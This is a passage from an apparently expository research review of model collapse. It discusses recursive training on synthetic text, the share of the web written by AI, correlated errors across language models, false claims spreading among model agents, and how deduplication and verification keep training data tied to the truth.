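The feedback model treats every share as exact, as though each corpus were infinitely large. In a finite corpus, a rare claim can vanish even at T = 1. If a claim makes up 0.001 of a model's output and the next corpus contains 1,000 samples of that output, the claim will appear once on average. The chance that it doesn't appear is 0.999 raised to the power 1,000, or 37%. A model trained only on those samples can't learn the missing claim, and neither can later models trained only on its output. The chance that the claim has disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

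Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that one answer eventually replaces all the others if every model copies its training data perfectly and trains only on a fixed number of samples from its predecessor. The chance that a particular answer is the one that remains equals its share in the original data. Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads or dies out by chance alone.

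When chance removes variety, average accuracy at T = 1 stays the same, but the majority vote loses its advantage. Suppose that on each of many questions, 60% of statements are right. The original model is right 60% of the time at T = 1, and near T = 0 it is right on every question because it always gives the majority answer. Chance eventually leaves only one answer to each question, so the last model gives that answer at any temperature and is right on 60% of the questions. If the right answer had started at 40% on every question, the same process would have raised accuracy near T = 0 from zero to 40%.

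Common answers take a long time to disappear this way. By a standard approximation from population genetics, a 60–40 split among 1,000 statements would last about 1,350 rounds on average, but the same split among ten statements would last only about 13. Chance therefore mainly threatens rare claims and obscure subjects. Human text also brings back lost claims, so a claim is permanently lost only if no new text mentions it.

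### What repeated learning converges on

Learners also change what they pass on. Linguists study this with iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain learns from examples produced by the one before. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied learners who reason by Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible language before the learner hears any examples. The learner then hears some examples, updates those probabilities, and picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain grows, the chance that a learner picks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke.

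This happens because the original examples influence the chain only once, while the prior influences every step. Once the languages along the chain occur in the same proportions as in the prior, they stay that way. A learner drawn from those proportions produces the mix of examples that the next learner's prior predicts, so updating leaves the proportions unchanged on average.

In one example, there are two languages, and the learners' prior gives the first a probability of 0.6. The languages agree on half of the objects, and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time. Each learner hears one example. If the first person in the chain speaks the second language, the chance that the next one speaks the first language is 0.36. The chance rises to 0.50 for the next learner and 0.56 for the one after, and soon reaches 0.6.

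If each learner picks the most probable language instead of picking at random, the first language takes up about 95% of the chain in the long run. This holds for any prior probability between 0.5 and 0.95, so a slight initial preference has the same effect as a strong one. Choosing the most probable language resembles sampling near T = 0, except that the learner chooses a whole hypothesis rather than one answer or token at a time.

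The word "prior" here covers anything that makes an idea easier to adopt, including limited memory and knowledge from other subjects. In a language model, it could include a bias towards familiar names. Whether repeated training leads towards the truth then depends on whether the model's biases favour it. The proof doesn't account for new evidence from outside the chain, which fresh human text can provide.

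More examples slow the drift. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, analysed learners who estimate the average of some quantity from m examples. After n learners, the influence of the starting value has shrunk to cⁿ, where

c = 1/(1 + v/(m·v₀))

Here v is the variance of the examples and v₀ is the variance of the prior. If the two are equal, 11% of the original influence remains after ten learners who each see four examples, and 78% remains if each sees 40.

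An experiment with 135 people showed the same pattern. Participants saw a horizontal bar, marked a position on a vertical slider, and learned from feedback which position went with each length. Their answers in a later test became the training examples for the next person. The first person in each chain learned that longer bars went with lower positions, the opposite of what people tend to expect. When each person trained on four examples, all five chains switched to the expected relationship within ten generations. With 40 examples, three of five chains had still not switched after 11 generations. It made no difference whether the 40 were all different or were four examples shown ten times each. For language models, a huge corpus should likewise slow the drift towards a model's biases, but it would not change the direction.

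Conformity preserves traditions less reliably than it seems to. If everyone in a population copies the majority, any tradition should last indefinitely, whether it is true, false or arbitrary. Morgan and Thompson tested this in 2020 by adding shared biases to a model of conformist copying, as described in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (Manning, Thompson and Morgan, 2024). The biases tended to override conformity, which preserved differences between groups only if people had no bias or if conformity was strong.

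In Manning and colleagues' model, a small shared bias is enough to shift a group's average behaviour. People want to adopt that average, but they estimate it from a few observations, and the bias pulls each estimate slightly to one side. If everyone observes ten others and the bias counts for a tenth of an observation, each generation moves about 1% of the way towards the biased value. Half of the original difference is gone after 70 generations, and almost none remains after 700. The bias persists because copying the average removes only random differences between people, not an error they all make in the same direction.

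The feedback model gives a similar result for a question with two answers. Suppose everyone starts with the right answer, all new text is synthetic, and a fixed share of right answers turns into wrong ones in every round. At T = 0.9, a distortion of 3% per round is enough to eventually eliminate the right answer. At T = 0.5, the right answer survives unless the distortion exceeds 17%. This is the exception that Morgan and Thompson found for strong conformity. The same effect protects false majorities equally well from small corrections.

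Manning and colleagues found that when a group copies successful behaviour, it settles in the long run somewhere between its bias and the behaviour that works best in its environment. Copying popular behaviour gives a different result because popularity depends only on what others already do, not on how well the behaviour works.

### What counts as model collapse?

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a process in which models' output pollutes the training data of the next generation of models, which then learn a distorted picture of reality. In early collapse, models lose information about rare events. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

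The researchers tested this by further training OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. Each model then generated continuations of passages from the original articles, and the next model trained on those. After several rounds, models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability. They also produced some text that the first model would never have generated, so errors accumulated as variety fell. Performance declined noticeably when the researchers used no original text for training, but only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of it each round.

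That experiment does not isolate loss by chance, because the models generated text with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and favours the most probable ones. This has some of the effect of a low temperature. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, not how many facts they got right.

In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues questioned whether new data would replace the old, arguing that text accumulates. They showed that models avoid collapse if synthetic data is added to the original data instead of replacing it. They used "collapse" to mean error that keeps growing from one generation to the next.

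A simple case shows why accumulation helps. Suppose models write at T = 1 and each round produces a batch of the same size. The share of right answers in a new batch equals the share in the corpus plus a chance error. If the batch replaces the corpus, the whole error carries over, and after ten rounds the variance is about ten times that of one batch. If the batch is added to the corpus, the second batch makes up half of the total, the third batch one third, and so on, so the variance is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

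Accumulation does not remove a tipping point, however, because sharpening pushes every batch in the same direction, so its effects don't average out. In the first example with T = 0.5, the right share falls from 0.40 towards 0.25, reaching 0.26 after five rounds of replacement. If each new batch has the same mix of human and synthetic text but is added to the old corpus, the share still falls towards 0.25, but more slowly, reaching 0.34 after five rounds.

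Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues used a stricter standard and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They describe "strong model collapse", in which synthetic data stops a model from improving as its corpus grows. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *FORTIFAI* that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause this, and that larger models or datasets do not reliably prevent it.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose that 60% of human statements on some question are right, and that 1% of the corpus comes from a model that is right 20% of the time. As the corpus grows, the share of right statements approaches 0.596 instead of 0.600. With fewer than about 15,000 statements, sampling error is larger than this difference. With more, the difference is larger, and adding data of the same kind can't remove it. This counts as collapse under Dohmatob and colleagues' definition because the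 error never reaches zero, but not under Gerstgrasser and colleagues', which only requires the error to stay bounded. The majority answer is still right, and a model near T = 0 would give it every time.

Other definitions of collapse lead to further disagreements. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines it as the near certainty that a model ends up at least some fixed distance from the true values. The paper uses this definition rather than an average over many imagined training histories because developers normally carry out only one. With loss by chance, the average over many histories can stay at 60% right while each single history ends at either 0% or 100%.

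*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, objects that researchers can disagree about whether the same results show collapse, and recommends that they state which kind of decline they mean. Ott's 2025 thesis, *Context Collapse*, proves for two simple statistical models that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or developers keep the old data. This fits Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result but adds a second way to avoid collapse, since larger samples reduce the random error in each round.

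Real models also learn from one another's text. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each model or data source to every model that learns from it. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data. Whether a model collapses depends on the arrows. A model that learns only from another model's text can remain accurate if that other model learned from natural data. But a model that learns from one good source and one model that trains only on its own text will collapse, because the second source keeps getting worse.

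In Wu and colleagues' theory, natural data comes from the distribution that the models are trying to learn, so collapse means losing fidelity to human text. If most human statements on a question are wrong, a model that avoids collapse will reproduce that mistaken majority.

Some researchers think collapse could be harmless or even useful. *Position: The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) considers the view that repeated training might remove invalid information, including biases, because it has less support in the world. That could happen if true claims were easier for models to learn or if people corrected false ones. Random loss alone would not have this effect, because it removes rare truths as readily as rare errors, and sharpening removes the less common answer whether it is true or false.

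### Ten generations of self-training

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested whether iterated learning explains how models decline. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 50,000 passages, had them write 50,000 new ones at a temperature of 0.8, and repeated this for ten generations. Each round started from the original pretrained model, much as in a chain of people who all begin with the same biases, so changes could pass between generations only through the text.

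Their main measure was compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. For example, a sentence about Mary giving John a book and one about a teacher giving a student a prize describe similar events, so they raise the score if they share a grammatical pattern. Experiments with people suggest that languages become regular when people have to learn them from few examples, but stay expressive only if people also have to use them to communicate. Guo and colleagues therefore predicted that compositionality would rise at first and then fall.

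With LLaMA-2-7B, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The early rise might have come from removing inconsistencies in the original text. To check, the researchers started again from artificial text with completely regular grammar. The score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, and then dropped to 0.33. Lower temperatures made the peak come earlier, in the second generation at T = 0.5 compared with the fourth at T = 1. Training on only 5,000 passages also made it come earlier.

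They then compared three ways of choosing which passages to pass on:

| Passages kept | Compositionality after ten generations |
|---|---|
| All | 0.31 |
| A random 70% | 0.33 |
| The best 70%, as scored by another model | 0.48 |

LLaMA-2-13B scored each passage on whether a reader could recover information from it, whether it was consistent, and whether its meaning survived a summary. The random filter made no significant difference, so the improvement did not come from discarding text alone. Mistral-7B gave almost the same result with the quality filter (0.47).

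Without a filter, rare forms declined most. Guo and colleagues sorted 50 grammatical constructions by frequency and found that the rarest quarter kept 32% of its variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Irregular verbs followed the same pattern. By the third generation, "wringed" was replacing "wrung", but "went" mostly survived all ten generations. The researchers also treat a slower fall in word frequency from common to rare words as a sign of narrowing, but this is harder to interpret because by itself it would mean that the models used words more evenly.

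Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, describes a similar loss in machine translation. Translation systems tended to turn the English "president" into the masculine French *président*, and after repeated training the feminine plural *présidentes* vanished. This loss reduces variety and also causes errors whenever a sentence is about several female presidents.

Guo and colleagues did not test whether their models' statements were true. A false claim can be clear, consistent and easy to summarise, so it could pass the quality filter. A filter's effect on factual accuracy depends on how much more often it keeps right statements than wrong ones. In the feedback model with s = 0.8, h = 0.55 and T = 0.5, the tipping point drops from about 0.48 to 0.22 if a filter is twice as likely to keep a right statement as a wrong one and developers generate enough text to keep s the same. A corpus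 at 0.40 would then recover, but one already stuck at 0.13 would rise only to 0.18. The filter could have prevented the false majority in that second corpus, but it isn't strong enough to reverse it.

### Experiments that test for facts

Shabgahi and colleagues came closer to measuring lost accuracy. They trained models in six stages. At each stage the current model rewrote all the earlier training text, and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15%. They then gave the models the beginnings of statements from the original text, each with a true and a false continuation, and counted how often the models gave the true one the higher probability.

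Shabgahi and colleagues also tried changing the training loss. Models tend to assign unusually high probabilities to text they generated, so the new loss ignores any token whose predicted probability is already above a threshold such as 0.9. On Wikipedia text, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way retained more facts after six stages than one trained with the ordinary loss. The researchers report that models could be trained on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they declined.

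The method should slow the growth of true and false majority answers alike, because the model's confidence does not depend on whether an answer is true. The test also treats the original text as correct, so it can detect that a model has lost information from Wikipedia, but not that it has preserved an error from Wikipedia.

To test for entrenchment, researchers would have to start with a false majority, let the human text improve, and count right answers over several generations at different temperatures and synthetic shares. Neither Shumailov and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues varied the truth of the human text in this way. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) addresses a related concern, the continuous narrowing of ideas as models learn from synthetic text, and its remedy is to use several different models. Several models could keep a minority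 answer in circulation if they disagreed, but not if they had all learned the same false majority from overlapping corpora.

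## Has model-written text already changed what people and models learn?

Between a tenth and a third of English-language web pages now contain text that AI wrote or edited, depending on how researchers measure it. Language models share many of their mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. In experiments, false claims spread easily through groups of models and persist after their source is gone. But studies so far have not documented the full loop, in which a false claim written by one model enters a later model's training data and becomes that model's answer.

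### How much of the web do models write?

The largest estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the public web that developers use for much of their training text. In August 2026, about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters contained AI-written or AI-edited text. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

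| Kind of page | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites with the most important incoming links | 11.6% |
| Sites with the least important incoming links | 27.5% |

Almost four-fifths of the growth since 2021 came from the less-linked sites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations.

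These figures depend on AI detectors. Some detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI text. Others measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because models tend to write predictable text. Both kinds miss some AI text and flag some human text by mistake. Let a be the share of AI pages that a detector flags and b the share of human pages that it flags. If it flags a share f of all pages, the true share of AI pages is

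(f − b)/(a − b)

Visokay and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate, b, from pages collected before 2022, when language models wrote almost none of the web. Their main detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. A commercial detector flagged two of the 20,100 old pages it was tested on, which suggests that the main detector's flags were mistakes. On labelled examples of AI text, the main detector caught about 73% of the English texts but only 36% of those in other languages. At the English rates, if the detector flagged 25% of pages, the true share of AI-written pages would be about 30%.

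The published uncertainty range, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. The second detector could barely tell AI pages from human ones on the real web, so the estimate depends mostly on one detector. If that detector misses more of the text from recent models than it did in the tests, the true share is higher.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study. They ran the same detector on English-language pages from the same archive, and it flagged only 10% of those collected in July 2026. They did not correct for the detector's errors, and they set it to flag only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. But by the formula above, missed pages alone could explain the gap between 10% and 33% only if the detector missed more than 70% of AI pages. Part of the gap probably comes from the studies counting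 different pages. Neither figure deserves much more trust than the other until someone applies both methods to the same pages.

The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's November 2022 release. However, Pew Research Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random sample. Visokay and colleagues cite two other estimates for new English-language pages, one of about 35% by mid-2025 and one of nearly half.

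More closely edited sources have less AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 and detected AI text in about 9%. For Wikipedia, *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that AI may have written over 5% of newly created English articles. Most English Wikipedia articles are older than ChatGPT, so AI has probably written a much smaller share of the whole encyclopedia.

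Researchers can also estimate AI use without judging individual documents. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) tracks words that models overuse, such as "these". In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, compared with the 33% expected from human writing. This implies that AI helped with at least (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 25%, of the abstracts. The share would be higher if some AI-assisted abstracts didn't contain the word.

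In the feedback model, the synthetic share s is the share of statements on a question whose answer came from a language model. These studies did not measure that share, and their figures can't stand in for it because AI often only polishes claims that a person supplied. The share of AI text also matters less than how varied that text is. If s were 0.24 and models wrote at T = 0.5, a small false majority would shrink by about half in each round. If models always gave the most common answer, the same 24% could keep a false majority in place until 66% of human statements were right.

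In the newspaper study, articles flagged as AI-written were 8.2 times as likely as the others to contain invented claims. AI may not be the only cause, since newspapers that rely on it may also have fewer people to check facts.

### Are models independent sources?

Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, and random choice would give 13%.

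Random choice is too low a baseline for how often models agree when they are wrong, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Suppose that on each question, three-quarters of wrong answers go to one option and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two models that erred independently would then choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²). The 60% figure therefore doesn't prove that models learned their mistakes from the same texts, but shared errors make majority voting less reliable whatever their cause.

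*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how often every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer. This almost never happened in competition mathematics, but it happened on 3% of graduate-level science questions. Checking for disagreement among the models would not have caught these errors.

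Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which would make three people equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones. The real difference is probably smaller. Forecasters who all sensibly give an event a 70% chance will share a large error if it doesn't happen, and the figures for people come from earlier research.

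Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only slightly. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after controlling for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models judging other models' answers were about as correlated across companies as within them. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, treating the judges' votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when the test accounted for the correlation.

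Some shared errors come from the test format. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounted for such preferences and still found confident wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models. But it used only 46 questions, too few to be sure how much of the overlap was due to chance.

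### Why do models agree?

Parikh's survey asks models for one-word answers to questions that have no wrong answers, so it avoids the problem of tempting wrong options and shows conformity rather than error. When each model gets one vote, the most common answer gets 75% of the votes on average, compared with 34% among people asked similar questions.

Some of this agreement begins in pretraining. Parikh gave several pretrained-only models a short list of popular answers to each question. The models ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. They had not yet learned to act as assistants, so overlapping corpora are a likely cause. Later training strengthens this agreement and is the most commonly cited main cause of repetitive output in the research that *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews.

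*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers picked out of the same documents. In a typical document, two models shared 8.7 of their 14 choices, and two readers shared 4.1. Models from different countries agreed slightly more than models from the same country, which is evidence against explaining the results by national differences in training text. Shared training text could still be the cause, because developers in many countries use Common Crawl.

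Models can also become alike by training on one another's output. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that even an unstated preference can pass from one model to another. They had a model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This worked only when the two models had the same or nearly the same starting point. Ordinary training examples can pass on a preference or a false claim more directly, by stating it. Companies rarely publish all their training data, so we can't tell from these studies how much of the similarity comes from shared web text and how much from training on other models' output.

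### What happens when models pass on stories and claims?

Psychologists study how stories change by having each person retell the previous person's version. In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield ran five of these transmission-chain experiments with ChatGPT, using stories from earlier experiments with people. ChatGPT summarised a story, then summarised the summary, and so on. Like people, it tended to keep details that were negative, warned of a threat, concerned social relationships, fitted gender stereotypes or defied biology. The experiments did not test whether the surviving details were true, but keeping threatening details could help an alarming falsehood survive after a less alarming correction is lost.

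In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Jérémy Perez and colleagues had models rewrite texts many times and tracked properties such as toxicity and length. Different texts drifted towards similar values, much as the theory of iterated learning predicts. Testing a model on a single rewrite would miss most of this drift. It was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instructions gave the model more freedom.

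Models also reach agreement more readily than people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) recreated 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each model one participant's initial answer. The model groups reached full agreement about 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. When Shao changed the puzzle so that models could not rely on a memorised solution, groups of reasoning models agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

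In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues tested how false claims spread among model agents, which are models that can search, remember and publish. They wrote 540 false claims about invented things, such as products. In the main experiment, one of six agents had instructions to promote a claim, and the other five judged it over ten rounds. Each round, the agents searched a small simulated web, read messages from their neighbours, decided whether to accept the claim and updated their private memories. The promoter published a supporting article every round, and so did any other agent that accepted the claim.

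| Model | Accepted the claim when asked alone | Accepted it after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

The second column of figures averages results across three patterns of contact between agents. The pattern made little difference for most models. The plausibility of a claim mattered more, but 82% of the Qwen agents accepted even claims that the researchers classed as impossible, compared with 98% for the most plausible claims.

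The false beliefs persisted after their promoter was removed. When Yu and colleagues removed it halfway through experiments with two smaller models, acceptance five rounds later was within 0.8 percentage points of its earlier level. Corrections worked only partly. For Qwen3-8B, adding articles that refuted the claim lowered acceptance from 84% to 57%, and sending a correction to every agent lowered it to 28%.

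Acceptance stayed high even when the other agents published nothing, so repetition was not essential to this result, although it looks like an information cascade. The test was also unusually hard because the claims concerned invented things. The background pages contained nothing about them, and almost all the direct evidence came from the promoter or from agents it had persuaded. On a real question, an agent could usually find independent sources. Yu and colleagues also didn't retrain any model, so the false claims remained in memories and web pages, not in what the models had learned from a corpus.

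### How do people and models influence each other?

People now read model-written text, write with models' help, and publish text that later models learn from. The clearest measured effects are on style. Bestvater and colleagues found that long dashes became about twice as common on web pages between 2023 and 2026. But style and substance can change separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI can standardise programmers' coding conventions while their problem-solving strategies remain varied.

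*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which many authors share a writing assistant that may keep learning from their writing. In the model, the assistant can make each author's writing easier to understand while reducing variety across the group. Under some conditions, assistants adapted to individual authors preserve more of that variety.

In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Katherine Collins, Umang Bhatt and Ilia Sucholutsky extended Rogers' simulation to a population that can copy an AI system, which learns from the population. They compared ways users, developers and regulators could improve what the population knows. They also considered whether relying on AI might make people worse at learning for themselves.

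In Rogers' model, if people in the earlier example lost practice and individual learning reduced their payoff by 0.4 instead of 0.3, the long-run average payoff would fall from 0.7 to 0.6. The share of people with the right behaviour would fall from 44% to 22%, because more people would copy instead of checking for themselves. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not come from observations of AI users.

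In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn them again from what users write, which could entrench false beliefs. They tested this with simulations and with WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations between people and OpenAI's models. The variety of ideas in the conversations dropped suddenly after the release of new model versions and stayed lower.

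The drop fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or suit different tasks, and either could change what people talk about. A loss of variety also doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became less accurate, since variety falls when people drop a mistaken idea. The claim that false beliefs become entrenched is therefore still an inference from the simulations and theory.

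### Has a later model learned an earlier model's mistake?

To demonstrate the full loop, researchers would need to find a false claim that began in a model's output, locate it in a later corpus, and show that a model trained on that corpus repeats it without searching the web. None of the studies above does all of this, but they do support the separate steps: models write false claims, some of their text reaches Common Crawl, and Churina and colleagues showed that further training on false statements can change a model's answers. It would be surprising if no false claim had ever completed the loop, but how often this happens is unknown.

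Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation in which paid services posted many articles online promoting a smart wristband that did not exist. Several AI assistants later recommended the wristband. This isn't clear evidence that models learned the claim in training, because the assistants may have found the articles through a web search.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is better evidence that models learn errors from a corpus, but it did not begin with a language model. In 2025, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues traced this meaningless term to scientific papers from the 1950s, where a scanning error had joined words from neighbouring columns. A mistranslation from Persian probably helped it spread. GPT-3 and some later models completed passages with the phrase, while older models such as GPT-2 did not. It has also appeared in recent papers, some of which may have been written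 with AI. Nobody has shown that another model then learned the phrase from those papers.

Parikh found a plausible source for a model's answer, though the answer was not a false one. When asked to pick a word, the pretrained version of OLMo 3.1 32B, a model with public training data, never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid replies. After supervised fine-tuning, it chose that word 14% of the time. The fine-tuning data included artificial examples of a tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" was the word it returned most often. This is only a correlation, because the word also appears in other training examples. Researchers could search public training data for false claims in the same way, but they would also need to establish which of those claims a model had written first.

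## Which corrections keep copying tied to the truth?

Copying stays accurate if the sources are independent and somebody keeps checking claims against the world. Removing duplicate text helps with independence because it brings the number of documents closer to the number of sources, but it misses most paraphrases. Checking answers with a test that doesn't depend on other texts can overturn a false majority. Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer often raises its scores, but it also reinforces that answer when it is false.

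### Removing duplicate text

If 400 websites reprint one news agency's wrong date for a bridge, the pretraining data can contain 400 documents with that date, but they count as only one source under the jury theorem. Deduplication is meant to reduce this overcounting. Exact deduplication removes passages that match character for character, and near-duplicate methods also remove pages with small changes.

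The multilingual web corpus described in *FineWeb2* (2025) uses a common method for near-duplicates called MinHash. A program splits each page into overlapping five-word sequences. The similarity s of two pages is the share of all their distinct sequences that appear in both. Comparing every pair of pages directly would take too long, so the program computes 112 numbers for each page, in such a way that any one of them matches between two pages with probability s. It arranges these numbers in 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The chance of that is

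1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is 92% for a similarity of 0.8 but only 5% for 0.5. The program then keeps one page from each cluster of duplicates.

Light rewriting is enough to get a copy past the filter. Changing every twentieth word of a long page alters a quarter of its five-word sequences, which lowers the similarity to 0.6 and the chance of a match to 21%. If a journalist retells the agency's report in new words, the article will almost certainly get through.

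Deduplication can therefore move the majority in either direction. Suppose that 300 of the 400 wrong pages reprint the agency's text and 100 each reword it differently. Deduplication leaves 101 of them. If all 600 correct pages have different wording, the right year's share rises from 60% to 86%. But if 550 of the correct pages quote the same encyclopedia entry, only 51 remain, and the right year's share falls to 34%. The filter compares wording, not where a claim came from. It would also merge two short notices by people who had checked the date separately and happened to write the same sentence.

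Some newer methods compare meaning instead of wording, so they can catch paraphrases. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model research, describes one that uses a pretrained model to select documents that are distinct and varied in meaning. This method sped up training and improved accuracy on later tasks. However, a page that gives the year as 1932 is also very close in meaning to one that gives it as 1923, so a careless version could delete a correction as a duplicate of the mistake.

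Most measurements of deduplication concern memorisation. In 2021, Katherine Lee and colleagues found that removing repeated passages made models reproduce their training text word for word about ten times less often. *Merlin* (2026) summarises this work and two later results. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. In 2024, Igor Shilov and colleagues found that altered copies add about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact ones. Altered copies that a filter misses therefore matter nearly as much as the exact copies it removes. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that even aggressively deduplicated corpora still contain near-duplicates, reworded templates and pages with repeated content.

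FineWeb2 compared models trained on 350 billion tokens of text from before and after deduplication. Deduplication generally improved the models, but by very different amounts in different languages. Repeating some documents afterwards, based partly on how many copies each originally had, also helped, even in languages where deduplication had done little. This suggests that the number of copies carries some information about quality, perhaps because people tend to copy what they find useful. None of these experiments measured whether deduplication makes a model's factual answers more accurate.

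### Checking answers without relying on other texts

Deduplication only changes how much existing claims count, while verification adds evidence from outside the corpus, as individual learning does in models of cultural evolution. A program called a proof checker can test whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Developers can run a model's code on cases where they know the correct output, and a historian can check the original records for the date a bridge opened. These results don't depend on how many documents agree, so a single check can outweigh any number of copies.

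Each check also covers only part of what people want to know. Code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. A proof checker establishes that a formal statement is true, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how much checking adds. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix, the numbers that describe how it stretches space. At T = 0, the model was right to within 1% on 20.2% of test problems. When it proposed 50 candidates for each problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time, so the model often produced a right answer but couldn't pick it out.

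Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the first model's answers. A model trained on 10 million unchecked answers was less accurate than the first, even though it had learned from 50 times as many examples. When the researchers kept only answers correct to within 1%, accuracy nearly doubled.

The checking doesn't have to be perfect. Let p be the share of synthetic answers that are wrong, φ the chance that a filter keeps a right answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. For a simple model that learns to sort examples into two classes from unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that training succeeds completely if

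p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and fails completely if p is above that value. Rearranged, the condition is (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means that right answers must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. This is the majority condition of the jury theorem again, applied to the filtered text. If 60% of answers are wrong, unfiltered training fails, but a filter twice as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one is good enough. If 70% are wrong, that filter is too weak.

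In the eigenvalue experiment, the new model overtook the first with a filter that kept every right answer and roughly half of the wrong ones, so only about a third of the remaining answers were right. This minority was probably enough because wrong numerical answers tend to differ from one another, so no single wrong answer was common.

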